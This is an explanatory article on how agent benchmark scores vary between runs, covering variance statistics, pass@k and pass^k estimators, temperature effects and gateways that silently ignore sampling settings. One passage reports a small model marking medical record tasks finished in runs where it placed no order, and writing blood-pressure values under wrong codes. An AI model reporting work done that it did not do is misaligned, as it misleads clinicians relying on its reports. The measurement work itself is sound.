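In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between runs. They tested three open models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 task attempts. Within a combination, the highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Scores also varied at temperature 0, because the computation is not exactly repeatable.

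Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness solved 23.9% of tasks on average, but single runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who ran this agent once before and once after a change that had no effect could have measured a gain of five percentage points.

In an agent, small differences can grow because each step depends on the earlier ones. On one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". One run then looked in a single file and put its correction in the wrong place. The other searched the whole folder and solved the task.

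Chance within tasks made up more than half of the variance in Qwen3-32B's results in R2E-Gym. When every task scores 0 or 1, the between-task variance B and the within-task variance W add up to p(1 − p), which is 0.18 here. The score's standard deviation between runs was 1.4 points, which implies that W is about 0.10 and B about 0.08. Averaging ten runs instead of using one would reduce the standard error for new tasks from about 1.9 points to 1.4.

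Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The columns give the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they observed:

| True difference | SD 0.7 points | SD 1.5 points | SD 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
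| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. These figures are for a fixed set of 500 tasks, so they apply only to comparing the agents on those tasks. A claim about new tasks must also account for B.

Chance matters even more when a team cares about a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each result by AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above one that left on time. They tested three harnesses with two open models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

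The median standard deviation between runs of one pairing was 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst pairings were only 0.0095 apart. In comparisons of three runs each, the weaker pairing scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the harnesses apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Replacing one of the models with a larger one from the same family raised the average AUC by 0.0091. This gain was clearly real with 156 runs per model, but the smaller model would still have scored higher in 28% of single-run comparisons.

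The variation between runs is large relative to the score differences being compared, partly because there is only one task. A benchmark with hundreds of questions averages out much of the chance variation on individual questions.

### Five runs of ClinSeekAgent

With GPT-5.6 Sol, Wu and colleagues ran both the agent mode and Curated Input five times:

| Result | 1,800 text questions | 989 image questions |
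|---|---|---|
| F1 in the five agent runs | 59.3, 59.3, 59.6, 59.3, 59.5 | 62.5, 62.9, 62.6, 61.9, 62.2 |
| Standard deviation, agent mode | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Standard deviation, Curated Input | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average lead of the agent mode (95% interval) | 2.0 (0.9 to 3.1) | 2.7 (1.5 to 4.0) |
| Questions with the same F1 in all five agent runs | 80.9% | 70.5% |
| Questions with the same answer in all five agent runs | 70.8% | 29.7% |

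The agent mode scored higher in every run on both sets. Its lead on the text questions varied only from 1.6 to 2.3 points between runs, but the 95% interval is much wider because it also accounts for the choice of questions. More runs would therefore do little to narrow the interval.

Individual answers varied far more between runs than the average scores did. On almost three in ten text questions, the five runs did not all give the same answer. The figure for image questions overstates the disagreement, because some answers are free text and two runs can describe the same finding in different words.

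Wu and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between runs. As they calculate it, alpha is close to B/(B + W), the share of the variance that is between questions. It was 0.865 for the text questions and 0.882 for the image questions in the agent mode. Unlimited repeat runs would narrow the confidence interval of either score by only 6% or 7%.

Five totals are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. Wang recommends estimating W from the scores on individual questions instead. On the text questions, an alpha of 0.865 implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the five totals were probably closer together than usual.

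Part of the variation can come from the scoring. Wu and colleagues found that the overall score moved by about 0.4 points when the language-model judge scored the same image answers again. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests tool-using agents on tasks with images, measures the judge's variation separately. Across three complete runs, the standard deviation was 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi K2.6. When the judge scored the same runs three times, the standard deviation was 0.95 for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi K2.6. Repeated runs can therefore make an agent look less consistent than it is if the judge's variation isn't measured too.

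### Why the average can stay steady

An average score can stay nearly the same between runs even when many answers change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 300 questions in a set of 1,800, and always gets the same result on the rest. Two runs will disagree on about 150 questions, but the standard deviation of the number solved is √(300 × 0.25), or about 9 questions, which is 0.5 percentage points.

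Scores also vary less between runs when the test set is larger. With the same W, the standard deviation between runs on 1,800 questions is about half the figure for 500. This partly explains why ClinSeekAgent's scores are steadier than those on SWE-bench Verified.

Average scores also vary little between runs when most questions are either very easy or very hard for the agent. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports two sessions in which a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks four times. Across all eight runs, the agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so only the other 35 could change the total. It succeeded on 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 of 512 in the other. The estimated standard deviation of a session's score was 1.0 percentage points, compared with 1.75 if every attempt had had the same chance of success.

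A question's F1 score can stay the same even when the answer changes. If an agent names one correct diagnosis and one wrong one, replacing the wrong diagnosis with another wrong one leaves F1 unchanged. This helps explain why more text questions had the same F1 in all five runs than had the same answer. The change could still matter to a patient. Measures such as pass^k, which count only questions solved in every run, measure consistency better than an average does.

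### Whether the order of agents holds

The ranking may stay much the same even when scores move. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could speed up 32 scientific programs, scoring them by the average share of running time saved. Eight agents attempted every task three times on the first version of the benchmark. An agent's result on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, but its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.6 to 3.9 points.

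The same agents came first, second and last in all three rounds, but the order changed between third and fourth place and among fifth to seventh. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.79 to 0.86 between rounds. With eight agents, this means two or three of the 28 pairs switched order. The ranking was stable largely because the agents' average scores were far apart, ranging from 11.8 to 35.8.

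On the second version, 16 agents ran once per task, and many had similar scores. Two agents led the rest, but below them the bootstrap could not separate any two neighbouring agents in the table. Overall, it separated 64 of the 120 pairs. Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that single runs cannot rank agents whose scores differ by only a few points.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) does not rank its top models. Its 47 simulated cases are based on the real work of patient advocates, who help patients get care. In one real case, a patient with two kinds of public insurance needs a new walker. The advocate has to find out which plan pays, get a prescription and order the walker, all with the patient's permission. A run passes only if the agent reaches every required outcome, has the necessary permissions and evidence, and takes no prohibited action.

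Each of the 14 models ran every case three times. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 both passed 52.5% of their runs, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 49.6% and the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro with 48.9%. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5 runs from 41.8% to 63.1%, and the median interval width across all models is 22 percentage points. In a paired bootstrap, the best model was not significantly better than the next five.

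Applying the variance formula to the interval for Claude Opus 5 gives a B of about 0.08. With 47 cases, that would leave an uncertainty of about 8 points on either side of the score, however many times the test was repeated. A substantially narrower interval would require more cases.

The benchmark can still separate models whose scores are far apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 6.4% of its runs, and its interval, from 1.4% to 12.8%, lies far below those of the leading models.

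These results are compatible because a ranking can stay the same in every repeat and still be uncertain for new patients. The three rounds of Accelerate Bench used the same tasks, so they show how stable the order is on those tasks. The bootstrap in BABA-Bench also accounts for how the ranking might have changed with different cases.

### When one run is enough

One run per question is enough when the gap between two agents is several times its standard error. On SWE-bench Verified, a single run is usually enough to detect a 10-point difference. Accelerate Bench has only 32 tasks, but in one run Claude Sonnet 5.5 still led every agent outside the Claude family by at least 13.4 points, measured at the lower end of the 95% intervals.

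One run also makes sense when new questions are cheap. For a fixed total of N runs, the variance of a score is (mB + W)/N, which is smallest when m is 1. If new questions are expensive, Zhou and colleagues calculate the best number of runs per question as

m = √((W/B) × (cost of a new question / cost of a run))

With B and W from the example, about three runs per question are best if a new question costs 20 times as much as a run. When old hospital records already contain the answers, software can generate many questions from them, so it's usually better to add questions than runs. Physicians reviewed PhysicianBench's tasks, so each new task costs much more, and extra runs are a better use of the budget.

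A single run is not enough to choose between agents that score a few points apart on a small benchmark, or to estimate B and W separately. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per question. In their data, such a pilot gave a usable estimate even with half the problems.

The pilot should include every model in the comparison, because some vary more than others. In Accelerate Bench, the standard deviation between runs was 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. ClinSeekAgent's repeats cover only GPT-5.6 Sol, so they are weak evidence of how much scores vary for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, which often used up their output limit before answering.

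## Whether an agent gives the same patient the same answer

Two agents with the same average score can treat individual patients very differently. Suppose both score 60% on 100 questions. The steady agent solves the same 60 questions in every run and always fails the other 40. The variable agent has a 60% chance of solving any question in any run. Three runs of each question separate them:

| Share of questions solved | Steady agent | Variable agent |
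|---|---|---|
| In a single run, on average | 60% | 60% |
| In all three runs | 60% | 0.6³ = 21.6% |
| In at least one of three runs | 60% | 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% |

Either agent gets about 60 answers right in a single run, so one run doesn't show which agent is steadier. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that does. Testers run each task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. With many runs per task, the result is 1 for the steady agent and 0.04 for the variable one.

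A hospital that asks about each patient once can expect 40 wrong answers per 100 from either agent. If the patients the steady agent gets wrong have something in common, such as very long records, staff can learn not to use it for them. But rerunning it will never correct a wrong answer. Staff can't predict which patients the variable agent will get wrong, but they can run it twice and treat disagreement as a warning. Three runs of the variable agent will include at least one correct answer for about 94 patients in 100, which is useful if a doctor can recognize a correct answer on sight.

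### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

The three PhysicianBench measures extend to any number of runs k. Let p be the probability that an agent solves a particular question in one run. If runs are independent, the measures for that question are:

- pass@1 = p
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ (at least one success)
- pass^k = pᵏ (success every time)

A benchmark's score is an average over its questions, so it doesn't show whether an agent would answer the same question correctly every time. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out a program that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, for customer service agents, which have to handle the same request correctly every time. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run but only about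 25% in all eight runs.

If GPT-4o had the same 61% chance of solving every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%. The actual figure was higher because it solved some tasks almost every time. Testers therefore can't calculate pass^k from an average score. They have to estimate it for each task and then average the estimates.

Comparing the measures can also show why a score has risen. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) compared a Qwen model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks. Pass@1 rose by 4 to 15 points in all five business areas, but the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant. This fits their interpretation that the training mainly made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already solve.

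### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

Suppose c of n runs at a question succeed. The simple estimate of pass^k is (c/n)ᵏ. Yao and colleagues instead use C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With few runs, the two estimates of pass^3 can be far apart even when the success rate is the same:

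| Runs | Successes | (c/n)³ | C(c,3)/C(n,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.296 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.296 | 0.200 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.296 | 0.255 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.296 | 0.281 |

The simple estimate is too high on average because, as Milletarì and Kundu explain, it amounts to drawing runs with replacement. It can therefore count the same success more than once, as if each count were an independent success. With three runs per question, it would give the variable agent an average pass^3 of 35.5% instead of the true 21.6%. The steady agent would still get 60%, so the estimate would also understate the difference between them.

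The second estimate is correct on average but requires at least k runs. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves this for pass@k, and the same reasoning applies to pass^k. From n runs, an unbiased estimate exists only for polynomials in p of degree n or less, and pᵏ has degree k. One run per question can therefore measure pass@1 but not pass^3. Even three runs give little information about any one question. An agent with an 80% chance of solving it will succeed in all three runs about half the time and so look perfectly reliable.

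### MedAgentBench's case for single attempts

The case that Jiang and colleagues make for reporting only pass@1 has four steps:

1. In health care, a single wrong action or answer can have serious consequences.
2. An agent at work therefore has to succeed at the first attempt.
3. A test should mirror the conditions of use.
4. The score should therefore count single attempts, without credit for a success on a later try.

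This is a good argument against pass@k, but it doesn't justify running each question only once. Testers can measure pass@1 more precisely by running each question five times, scoring every run as a single attempt and averaging the results.

If one wrong order can harm a patient, that is a reason to repeat the test, because a hospital needs to know whether an agent that ordered correctly today would do so again tomorrow. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Same Patient, Different Order* that one attempt cannot show whether a wrong action recurs. Jiang and colleagues themselves suggest repeating the action tasks in future research.

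Higher scores haven't shown whether agents answer consistently. The best model in the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, solved 69.67% of the tasks in early 2025. By July 2026, *Cura 1T* (2026) reported 94.0% for a specialized healthcare model and 93.7% for the best general model in its comparison. An agent that scores 94% might fail the same 18 of the 300 tasks every time, or it might have a 6% chance of failing any task on each run, in which case it would solve only about 54% of the tasks in all ten of ten runs.

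### The same task, five times

Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated part of MedAgentBench and compared the orders as well as the scores. Five of the benchmark's ten task types can require the agent to write to the record. One asks it to record a blood pressure, and another asks it to refer a patient to a surgeon. The other three ask it to order a drug or test only if the latest laboratory result is low or out of date.

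The team took the first ten tasks of each kind and ran each task five times with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7, for a total of 1,000 runs. They used compressed versions that run on one consumer graphics card. Two runs counted as the same only if they sent the same data to the same address on the record server. A missing order counted as a difference.

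| Result | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of runs passed | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |
| Tasks with an order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Of these, orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Orders differed but the verdict did not | 3 | 10 | 3 | 22 |
| An order in some runs but not in others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| A different code, value or dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
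| Pairs of runs with different orders | 8% | 29% | 33% | 78% |

At the higher temperature, Llama never gave the same orders in all five runs of a task. In one task it had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run entered "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure, another entered 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, and a third entered 77 under the diastolic code. In a magnesium task, one run prescribed a gram of the drug and another recorded an observation instead.

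Agents sent other orders to the wrong address. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent an identical order to two addresses the agents had used, the record server accepted it at one and refused it at the other. An agent in MedAgentBench would never receive that refusal, because the harness doesn't forward orders to the server and reports success whenever it can read the data.

On 26 tasks, Llama placed an order in some runs but not others. These tasks had 72 runs without an order, and Llama marked the task as finished in 61 of them. Ordering nothing may have been correct in some of these runs, since certain tasks require an order only for an abnormal result.

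In 38 cases across the four columns, the orders changed between the five runs but the verdict did not. The agent failed all five runs in 36 of these cases. In the other two it passed all five, and the orders differed only in the wording of a label next to the same code.

The study therefore shows that weak agents can fail in different ways on the same task, but Bellibatlu and colleagues say that testing whether strong agents succeed inconsistently would require stronger models. They also warn against generalizing from the rates, which come from two small models on one benchmark. Compression is unlikely to fully explain the variation. With a less compressed version of Qwen at temperature 0.7, orders still varied on the same ten tasks, although the agent left orders out more often and no longer sent them to different addresses.

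Pass^k cannot detect whether an agent's failures vary between runs. A question that an agent fails in every run scores 0, whether the agent repeats one mistake or makes five different ones. The difference matters because a hospital can build a check against a recurring mistake, but five different mistakes are harder to anticipate. Scores can also hide changes in stronger systems' answers, as happened when Wu and colleagues repeated their text questions with GPT-5.6 Sol.

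Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend measuring such changes by reporting the share of pairs of runs whose orders differ, as in the last row of the table. The share of tasks with any difference can rise but not fall as testers add runs, so it can't be compared between studies with different numbers of runs.

### Three runs of PhysicianBench

Liu and colleagues ran each of PhysicianBench's 100 tasks three times with 12 models from the first half of 2026. GPT-5.5, the best of them, solved an average of 46.3% of the tasks per run, but only 28% in all three runs.

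The published figures are consistent with GPT-5.5 solving 28 tasks in all three runs, 21 in two, 13 in one and 38 in none. On that breakdown, it solved 62 tasks at least once, but fewer than half of those all three times. For the other 34, a doctor might get a complete solution on one attempt and not on the next.

The paper's printed results also don't match its formulas. Liu and colleagues give (c/n)ᵏ as their formula for pass^3, which would produce 34.7% on these counts, but the printed 28% is the share of tasks solved in all three runs, which is the unbiased estimate. For pass@3 they give the unbiased formula, which would produce 62%, but the printed 57.4% fits the simple formula 1 − (1 − c/n)³. Anyone comparing these figures with another benchmark's would need to know which formula produced them.

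### Five conversations about the same question

*From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) introduced EHR-ChatQA, a benchmark in which an agent answers questions about a hospital database through conversation. A second language model plays the user and begins with a vague request. The agent has to ask what the user means, find the right terms in the database and write an SQL query. For instance, a user may ask about "Lopressor" when the database lists the drug as "metoprolol tartrate".

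In 286 of the 366 tasks, the user narrows the question step by step. In the other 80, the user changes the goal depending on what the agent finds. Lee and colleagues ran every task five times with seven models from 2024 and 2025. The three with the highest averages had these results, in percent:

| Tasks and model | Average | At least one of five runs | All five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed question: o4-mini | 81.3 | 96.5 | 57.7 |
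| Narrowed question: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 91.3 | 47.6 |
| Narrowed question: GPT-4o | 64.5 | 87.1 | 35.3 |
| Changed goal: o4-mini | 35.8 | 66.2 | 7.5 |
| Changed goal: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.0 | 65.0 | 3.8 |
| Changed goal: GPT-4o | 28.5 | 53.8 | 11.2 |

Across all seven models and both kinds of task, the share of tasks a model solved at least once was 36 to 62 points higher than the share it solved every time. A small gap doesn't always mean that an agent is reliable. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest gap, 36.2 points on the tasks with a changed goal, but it solved only 40% of those tasks even once.

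The simulated user worded its messages differently in each of the five runs. Lee and colleagues set the agents' temperature to 0 and attribute all the variation between runs to the user. Some of it may have come from the agents, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that coding agents' scores vary even at temperature 0. Pass^5 here measures whether an agent reaches the right answer in each of five different conversations with the same goal. This is closer to hospital use than an exact repeat, because two doctors rarely phrase a question the same way.

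Lee and colleagues also examined failed runs of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When an agent failed a task all five times, the most common cause (52%) was not finding all the relevant terms in the database. When it failed only some of the time, 75% of the failures were errors in the SQL query, often because the agent had lost track of an earlier condition. In their example, a user asks about patients with diabetes and then about those over 65, and the agent searches the whole patient population instead of only the patients with diabetes.

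Tools can also behave differently from one run to the next. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, deliberately caused tool failures, such as timeouts and data from the wrong patient. Agents then failed in 32% to 68% of runs on tasks they had solved when the tools worked. Pass^k measured with working tools can therefore overstate how reliable an agent would be in a hospital.

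### Where the order of models changes

An agent with a higher average score can have a lower pass^k. If the variable agent's chance of answering each question correctly rose from 60% to 80%, it would score higher than the steady agent on pass@1 (80% versus 60%) but lower on pass^3 (51% versus 60%).

PhysicianBench and EHR-ChatQA both contain reversals of this kind:

| Test | Higher average score | Higher score for solving every run |
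|---|---|---|
| PhysicianBench, three runs | Kimi K2.6: 17.0% against 16.7% | MiMo-v2.5-Pro: 6% against 5% |
| PhysicianBench, three runs | Qwen3.6-Plus: 13.7% against 6.0% | Gemini Pro 3.1: 3% against 2% |
| PhysicianBench, three runs | MiniMax M2.7: 8.7% against 6.0% | Gemini Pro 3.1: 3% against 1% |
| EHR-ChatQA, changed goal, five runs | o4-mini: 35.8% against 28.5% | GPT-4o: 11.2% against 7.5% |

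Chance could easily explain all four reversals, because each involves very few tasks. The PhysicianBench reversals depend on one or two tasks out of 100, and GPT-4o leads o4-mini by three tasks out of 80. The models' order is mostly the same elsewhere. GPT-5.5 leads PhysicianBench on both measures, although Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 tie for second on pass^3. On the 286 EHR-ChatQA tasks with a narrowed question, all seven models rank in the same order by average score and by pass^5.

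*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a larger test outside medicine, also found that the ranking changed. It ran newer models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1 but second on pass^20. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 17.60%. Even 17.60% is probably too high. It equals 89.2 of the 507 tasks, and a count of tasks solved in all 20 runs would be a whole number. A fractional count fits the simple formula, which gives a task solved in 19 of 20 runs a score of 0.36 instead of 0.

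## Temperature and why it cannot be held equal

Testers often set every model's temperature to 0 so that random token choices do not make answers vary between runs. But many closed models reject the setting, and some open models score much lower at 0 than at the temperature their developers recommend.

### How temperature works

Before writing each token, the model computes a score for every token it knows. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. At temperature T, a token i with score zᵢ has the probability

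pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities. With only three candidates, whose scores are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
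| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower temperature makes the model more likely to pick the highest-scoring token. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software always picks that token.

The same temperature can produce different amounts of randomness in different models. If a second model gives the three tokens scores of 4, 2 and 0, its probabilities at temperature 1 are the same as the first model's at 0.5. Only temperature 0 means the same thing for every model, which is a good reason to use it.

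Lowering the temperature can raise or lower an agent's average score, because the most likely token does not always lead to the best answer. Suppose a model must choose which part of a record to open, and gives the laboratory results a probability of 55% and the radiology reports 45%. At temperature 0 it opens the laboratory results in every run. If it can open only one part and the diagnosis is in the radiology reports, it fails every time, whereas at temperature 1 it would succeed in 45% of runs. If the diagnosis is in the laboratory results, temperature 0 is better.

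### Why answers still vary at temperature 0

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model does a vast number of additions for each token, many of them at once. Their order can depend on the chip and on the batch, the group of requests a server processes together. A tester who uses a shared service can't control whose requests are in the same batch. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model writes.

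Bjarnason and colleagues list rounding, parallel computation, hardware optimizations and batching as reasons why their coding agents' scores varied at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation between runs for any of their six pairings of model and harness.

Providers can also change a model without changing its name. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) cites a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. Accuracy on one task, telling prime numbers from composite ones, fell from 84% to 51%.

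Two requests sent on the same day may also reach different machines. Akimitsu used OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to the companies hosting each model and by default spreads them over several hosts. The open model DeepSeek R1 had two listed hosts, one that cut replies off at about 4,000 tokens and another that cut them off at about 16,000. Akimitsu excluded the host with the lower limit because it would have cut R1 off most often on the hardest problems.

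The longer an agent's run, the more chances there are for such a difference to send it down another path. Suppose that in every round there is a 1% chance that a rounding difference changes the agent's next tool call. The chance of at least one change is 1 − 0.99ⁿ over n rounds:

| Rounds used | Chance of at least one change |
|---|---|
| 8 (the MedAgentBench limit) | 8% |
| 40 | 33% |
| 200 (the ClinSeekAgent limit) | 87% |

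The final answer may still be the same after a change, for instance if the agent looks up the medications before the laboratory results instead of after. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the wording of two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

### Which models accept the setting

The companies' documentation shows that the restriction Wu and colleagues reported for Claude and GPT-5.6 during reasoning is widespread. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5, like Claude Opus 4.7, returns an error if a request sets a temperature other than the default. Anthropic gives this as a general rule, not one limited to reasoning.

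OpenAI's models have become stricter about temperature. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error that GPT-5 mini returns for a temperature of 0.2: "Only the default (1) value is supported." Another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, has a user-made table that lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none". OpenAI's strongest models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, now return an error when a request sets the effort to "none". If they too accept a temperature only at that setting, testers cannot set one for them.

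People who run an open model on their own hardware can choose any temperature because they control how each token is drawn. Many model developers recommend a value above 0. Bjarnason and colleagues used the recommended values of 0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2.

An open model does not always respond to the setting when someone else runs it. As Akimitsu reports, DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model warns that setting a temperature causes no error but has no effect. The outcome therefore depends on who runs the model as well as on whether its weights are public:

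| Model | Who receives the request | What happens to a temperature of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Error |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Works only with reasoning effort "none" |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 | Anthropic | Error |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5 | OpenRouter | Request succeeds without the setting |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | DeepSeek | Request succeeds, but the setting has no effect |
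| Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview | The tester's own server | Works |

### Gateways that drop the setting

The OpenRouter row matters most for published comparisons because the tester sees no error. Akimitsu asked 38 models to solve 60 graduate microeconomics problems, sending every request through OpenRouter with the temperature set to 0. As a check, on 17 June 2026 Akimitsu sent GPT-5.5 a request with a temperature of 1.5. OpenAI would have rejected this request, but OpenRouter returned a normal answer with no warning. Akimitsu concluded that OpenRouter had removed the setting and that GPT-5.5 had therefore run at its default temperature throughout.

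OpenRouter describes the same behaviour for Claude Sonnet 5. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that requests with a temperature will succeed but that the value will be "silently ignored". OpenRouter also disclosed that until 22 June 2026 it had ignored the reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models. A team could set both values, see every request succeed, and publish settings that the models never received.

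ClinSeekAgent also used an unnamed gateway and lists a reasoning budget of 4,096 tokens for Claude models. But Anthropic rejects fixed budgets on Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, so Claude Opus 5 probably ran with a different reasoning setting.

Showing that a model ignores the temperature setting is harder than showing that it rejects the setting. Akimitsu sent DeepSeek R1 the same problem twice at temperature 0. The answers agreed, but the working differed, and the amount of reasoning differed by about 13%. Akimitsu took this as confirmation of DeepSeek's warning, but models that do use a temperature of 0 vary too. In addition, the warning covers DeepSeek's own service, whereas Akimitsu's routing rule sent R1 requests to another host, Novita. A better test would send one prompt many times at temperature 0 and many times at a high temperature. If the answers vary equally at both temperatures,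 the setting probably has no effect.

The problem also affects comparisons of consistency. In Akimitsu's pilot, DeepSeek R1 changed its final answer between repeats on about a fifth of the problems, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, which does use the temperature setting, was steadier. Akimitsu argues that such figures are still meaningful, because a model that changes its answer does not have a stable one, whatever the cause. The figures fairly describe what users would experience, but they do not show which model is steadier under equal conditions, because one may have run at temperature 0 and the other at an unknown default.

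### How much temperature changes scores

Bjarnason and colleagues ran their coding agents ten times at the developer's suggested temperature and ten times at 0. These are the average percentages of tasks solved in two harnesses, R2E-Gym and nano-agent, a minimal one the team wrote itself:

| Model and harness | Suggested temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 | 19.2 |
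| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 22.3 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 | 35.4 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 63.8 |

DeepSWE-preview loses 11 to 15 points at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 hardly changes, so the gap between them depends on the temperature chosen. In R2E-Gym, the two models are almost level at their suggested temperatures but 16 points apart at 0.

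DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with further training on programming tasks. In the R2E-Gym harness, it beats Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points at the suggested temperatures but trails by 3.1 at temperature 0. The reversal on these tasks is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of the 3.1-point gap is about 0.7 points. Someone who tested both models at 0 in R2E-Gym would conclude that the extra training had made the model worse. In the nano-agent harness, DeepSWE-preview still leads at 0, by 20.4% to 16.4%.

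Bjarnason and colleagues attribute DeepSWE-preview's higher score at temperature 1.0 to exploration, where randomness helps the model find solutions it would otherwise miss. Repetition could also explain part of the difference, because a model that starts repeating itself at temperature 0 has almost no chance of stopping.

The results do not show that Devstral-2 is insensitive to temperature in general. Its temperature changed only from 0.2 to 0, and in the three-token example the leading token already has a probability of 99.3% at 0.2. DeepSWE-preview's temperature changed five times as much. To compare the models' sensitivity, a tester would need to run them all at the same series of temperatures.

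### Medical evidence

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, tested small open models at three temperatures on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing examination. Each model answered every question ten times at each temperature. The models used no tools. The table gives the average accuracy for five of the models and, in brackets, the share of questions on which the model chose the same option at least nine times out of ten:

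| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 71.7% (88%) | 70.1% (60%) | 69.1% (61%) |
| BioMistral-7B | 37.1% (75%) | 32.9% (34%) | 32.7% (35%) |
| MedAlpaca-7B | 34.2% (49%) | 28.9% (19%) | 29.0% (17%) |
| Granite 3.1 8B Base | 34.9% (40%) | 28.3% (18%) | 23.4% (16%) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 32.1% (79%) | 31.0% (58%) | 30.0% (43%) |

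Accuracy fell by about two points for some models and by more than eleven for Granite 3.1 8B Base, which changed their order. Granite leads Mistral-7B-Instruct by 2.8 points at a temperature of 0.3 but trails it by 6.6 at 1.0. Both are weak models, since guessing among five options would score 20%.

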